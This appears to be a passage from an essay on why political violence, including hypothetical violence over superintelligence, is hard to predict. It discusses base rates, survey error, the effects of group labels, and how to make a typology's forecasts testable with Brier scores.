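Even the better explanations of civil war do not predict it very well. In *The Perils of Policy by P-Value* (2010), Michael Ward, Brian Greenhill and Kristin Bakke re-examined the models of Fearon and Laitin and of Collier and Hoeffler. They counted a war as predicted if the model gave it a probability above 50%. By that standard, Fearon and Laitin's model predicted none of the wars in its own data, and Collier and Hoeffler's predicted three out of 46. Some statistically significant variables added almost nothing to predictive accuracy.

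A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it, but it can still be of little use for prediction. Suppose half of Fearon and Laitin's 6,610 country-years have a risk factor that doubles the chance of a new civil war, from 1.3% to 2.6%. There would be about 43 wars in the half without the factor and 86 in the half with it. Chance would produce a difference this large only about once in 7,000 tries, so the factor would easily count as significant. But someone who predicted a war in every country-year with the factor would be wrong 97% of the time.

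The 50% threshold is harsh, because a government that learns its risk of civil war has risen from 1% to 10% has learned something important, even though war is still unlikely. A better test of a model is whether wars follow about 10% of its 10% forecasts. Overall accuracy is not a useful test, because a forecaster who always said "no new civil war" would have been right in 98% of Fearon and Laitin's country-years.

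Forecasting has improved since 2010. Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run ViEWS, an early-warning system that publishes monthly forecasts of political violence up to three years ahead, for countries and for small areas within them. Systems like this are good at identifying places where violence will continue, largely because recent violence is a strong predictor of more. They are much less accurate at predicting new wars in countries that have long been peaceful, which Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call the "hard problem" of conflict prediction. A civil war over superintelligence would be an extreme example, since there has never been one for a model to learn from.

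### Opinions and actions

Predicting which individuals will become violent is even harder. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko separate radical opinion from radical action in their two-pyramids model. The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about a cause, through sympathisers and people who think violence for the cause is justified, to those who feel a personal duty to commit it. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through lawful activists and people who break the law, to terrorists.

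A person can be high on the opinion pyramid and low on the action pyramid, or the reverse. Most people who think violence is justified never commit any, and some people join a violent group because of a friend, a lover or a wish for excitement, and acquire its beliefs afterwards. People also don't have to move through the levels in order, and someone can go straight from doing nothing to an attack. A typology of attitudes covers only the opinion pyramid, so it might place someone accurately and still be little help in predicting what they will do.

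Surveys may not measure the opinions correctly. In *Current Research Overstates American Support for Political Violence* (2022), Sean Westwood and colleagues ran four survey experiments with 4,904 respondents. Earlier estimates of support for partisan violence had a median of 18.5%. When the researchers described specific acts clearly and accounted for inattentive respondents, their median estimate was 2.9%.

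Inattention can greatly distort survey results when the true figure is small. If 1% of people support violence, but 15% of respondents click "yes" or "no" at random, measured support will be 0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 50%, or about 8%, and nearly all of it will be noise. Westwood and colleagues also found that inattention exaggerated the relationship between support for violence and other attitudes, which is a reason for caution about the link that extremism researchers have reported between fear of technology and support for violence.

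Even a very accurate test would have trouble finding attackers, because there are so few of them. Imagine a million people who strongly oppose superintelligence, ten of whom will attack someone. A test correctly identifies 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Will attack | 9 | 1 |
| Won't attack | about 10,000 | about 989,990 |

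The test flags about 10,000 people, of whom nine are attackers. Police who investigated everyone flagged would investigate more than 1,100 people for each attacker they found. Half of the flagged people would be attackers only if the test flagged just one in about 111,000 harmless people.

A second test that was as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently would reduce the list to about 108 people, including eight attackers. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, because someone who posts angry messages online may look dangerous on both tests. Evidence of preparation, such as buying weapons or finding out where an executive lives, is probably more useful than a more detailed questionnaire about beliefs.

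Knowing only that someone is a strong opponent is a far weaker test. Even if strong opponents were 100 times as likely as other people to attack an AI executive, only ten of the million in this example would do so, and treating the whole type as dangerous would put the other 999,990 under suspicion too.

It is much easier to predict that someone in the group will attack than to predict who will. If each of the million people independently had a one in 100,000 chance of attacking someone, the chance of at least one attack would be about 1 − e⁻¹⁰, or over 99.99%. But this forecast depends on the group's size and rate of violence, which a typology doesn't provide.

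### Can labels create camps?

If labels help to create opposing groups, a typology could make its own forecast more likely to come true. In 1971, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues published the classic evidence that labels might do this, from experiments on British schoolboys. In one experiment, they assigned boys to two groups at random but told them that one group preferred Klee's paintings and the other Kandinsky's. Each boy then divided small sums of money between other boys whom he knew only by number and group. The boys tended to favour their own group, and some gave it less than they could have in order to increase its lead over the other.

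This favouritism is far from violence. The boys were handing out pennies, and they could not divide the money without thinking about the groups. Amélie Mummendey and colleagues later asked people to distribute bursts of unpleasant noise instead of rewards, and found that meaningless labels were generally not enough to make them treat the other group worse. People seem more willing to favour their own group than to harm the other.

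Labels probably matter more when they match identities people already have. In a 2015 study of American voters, Lilliana Mason found that people whose party and ideological identities matched were more biased against the other party, and angrier at it, than people with equally extreme policy views whose identities didn't match. Ideological sorting can therefore increase hostility without making people's policy views more extreme. This supports the concern of Bristow and colleagues that binary labels for views on AI could do harm, although Mason studied identities that had developed over decades.

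Describing the public as divided can also change people's attitudes. Matthew Levendusky and Neil Malhotra gave Americans news articles that portrayed the electorate as either polarised or moderate. Those who read about polarisation became more moderate on the issues but disliked the other party more. Articles about "doomers" and "accelerationists" might similarly bring readers' opinions on superintelligence closer together while making them less willing to cooperate.

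Disliking another group doesn't necessarily lead to anything worse. David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood used a trust game to change how people felt about the other political party, and found no sign that this affected their support for democratic norms. The evidence as a whole suggests that group labels can produce favouritism and some hostility, but not that they can lead people to organise for armed conflict.

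Researchers could test this for AI. Some participants would read a description of the debate as a contest between two named camps, while others would read the same opinions listed question by question. Both groups would then say how much they trust people who disagree with them, and whether they would work with those people on a shared goal such as better testing of AI systems. Repeating the questions a few months later would show whether any difference lasted.

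### Making a forecast testable

De Garis's forecast has an event, a deadline and something close to a probability. But few people reading it today will be alive in 2100 to see whether it was right, and he made no earlier forecast whose failure would count against the theory. A typologist who wanted evidence sooner could proceed as follows.

1. Fix the coding in advance. The typologist publishes the rules for sorting people into types, shows that two coders can apply them consistently, and doesn't change them after the event. The rules must also say what counts as an attack "over superintelligence", since attackers, like the one in Indianapolis, don't always explain their reasons.
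2. Name an event and a date. "Tensions will rise" could describe almost any year. "By the end of 2028, an organised group will have carried out at least three attacks on AI companies in one country, in order to stop superintelligence" is something that observers can check.
3. Give a probability. "Might" is compatible with any outcome, whereas someone who says 70% ten times should be right about seven times.
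4. Produce a rival forecast without the typology. For attacks, the rival might use each country's history of political violence and its number of data centres. The typology is useful only if adding it improves on this forecast.
5. Choose a scoring rule before the results are in. A common choice is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

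Suppose a typologist forecasts attacks in 40 countries over one year, and attacks occur in four of them. A rival who knows only the base rate assigns every country a 10% chance and gets a Brier score of 0.090, where lower is better. The typologist assigns a 30% chance to the ten countries with the largest Terran camps and 3% to the other 30. If three of the four countries with attacks are among those ten, the typologist scores 0.077, a clear improvement.

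However, if only two of the four had been among the ten, the typologist would have scored slightly over 0.090 and lost the whole advantage. With so few events, one attacker's decision can determine which forecast looks better, so the typologist would need several years of forecasts before drawing a conclusion. A rival who had also considered past violence and data centres might have scored 0.070, and the typologist would then need to show that adding the camps lowered that score further.

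Typologies can do well in tests like this. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. He used a questionnaire to distinguish "hedgehogs", who explain the world with one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many, and found that the foxes forecast more accurately. Tetlock could test his typology on thousands of forecasts, whereas wars and assassinations are rare. Researchers could test a typology of attitudes to superintelligence much sooner on common behaviour, such as who donates to a campaign, joins a protest or changes their vote because of AI.
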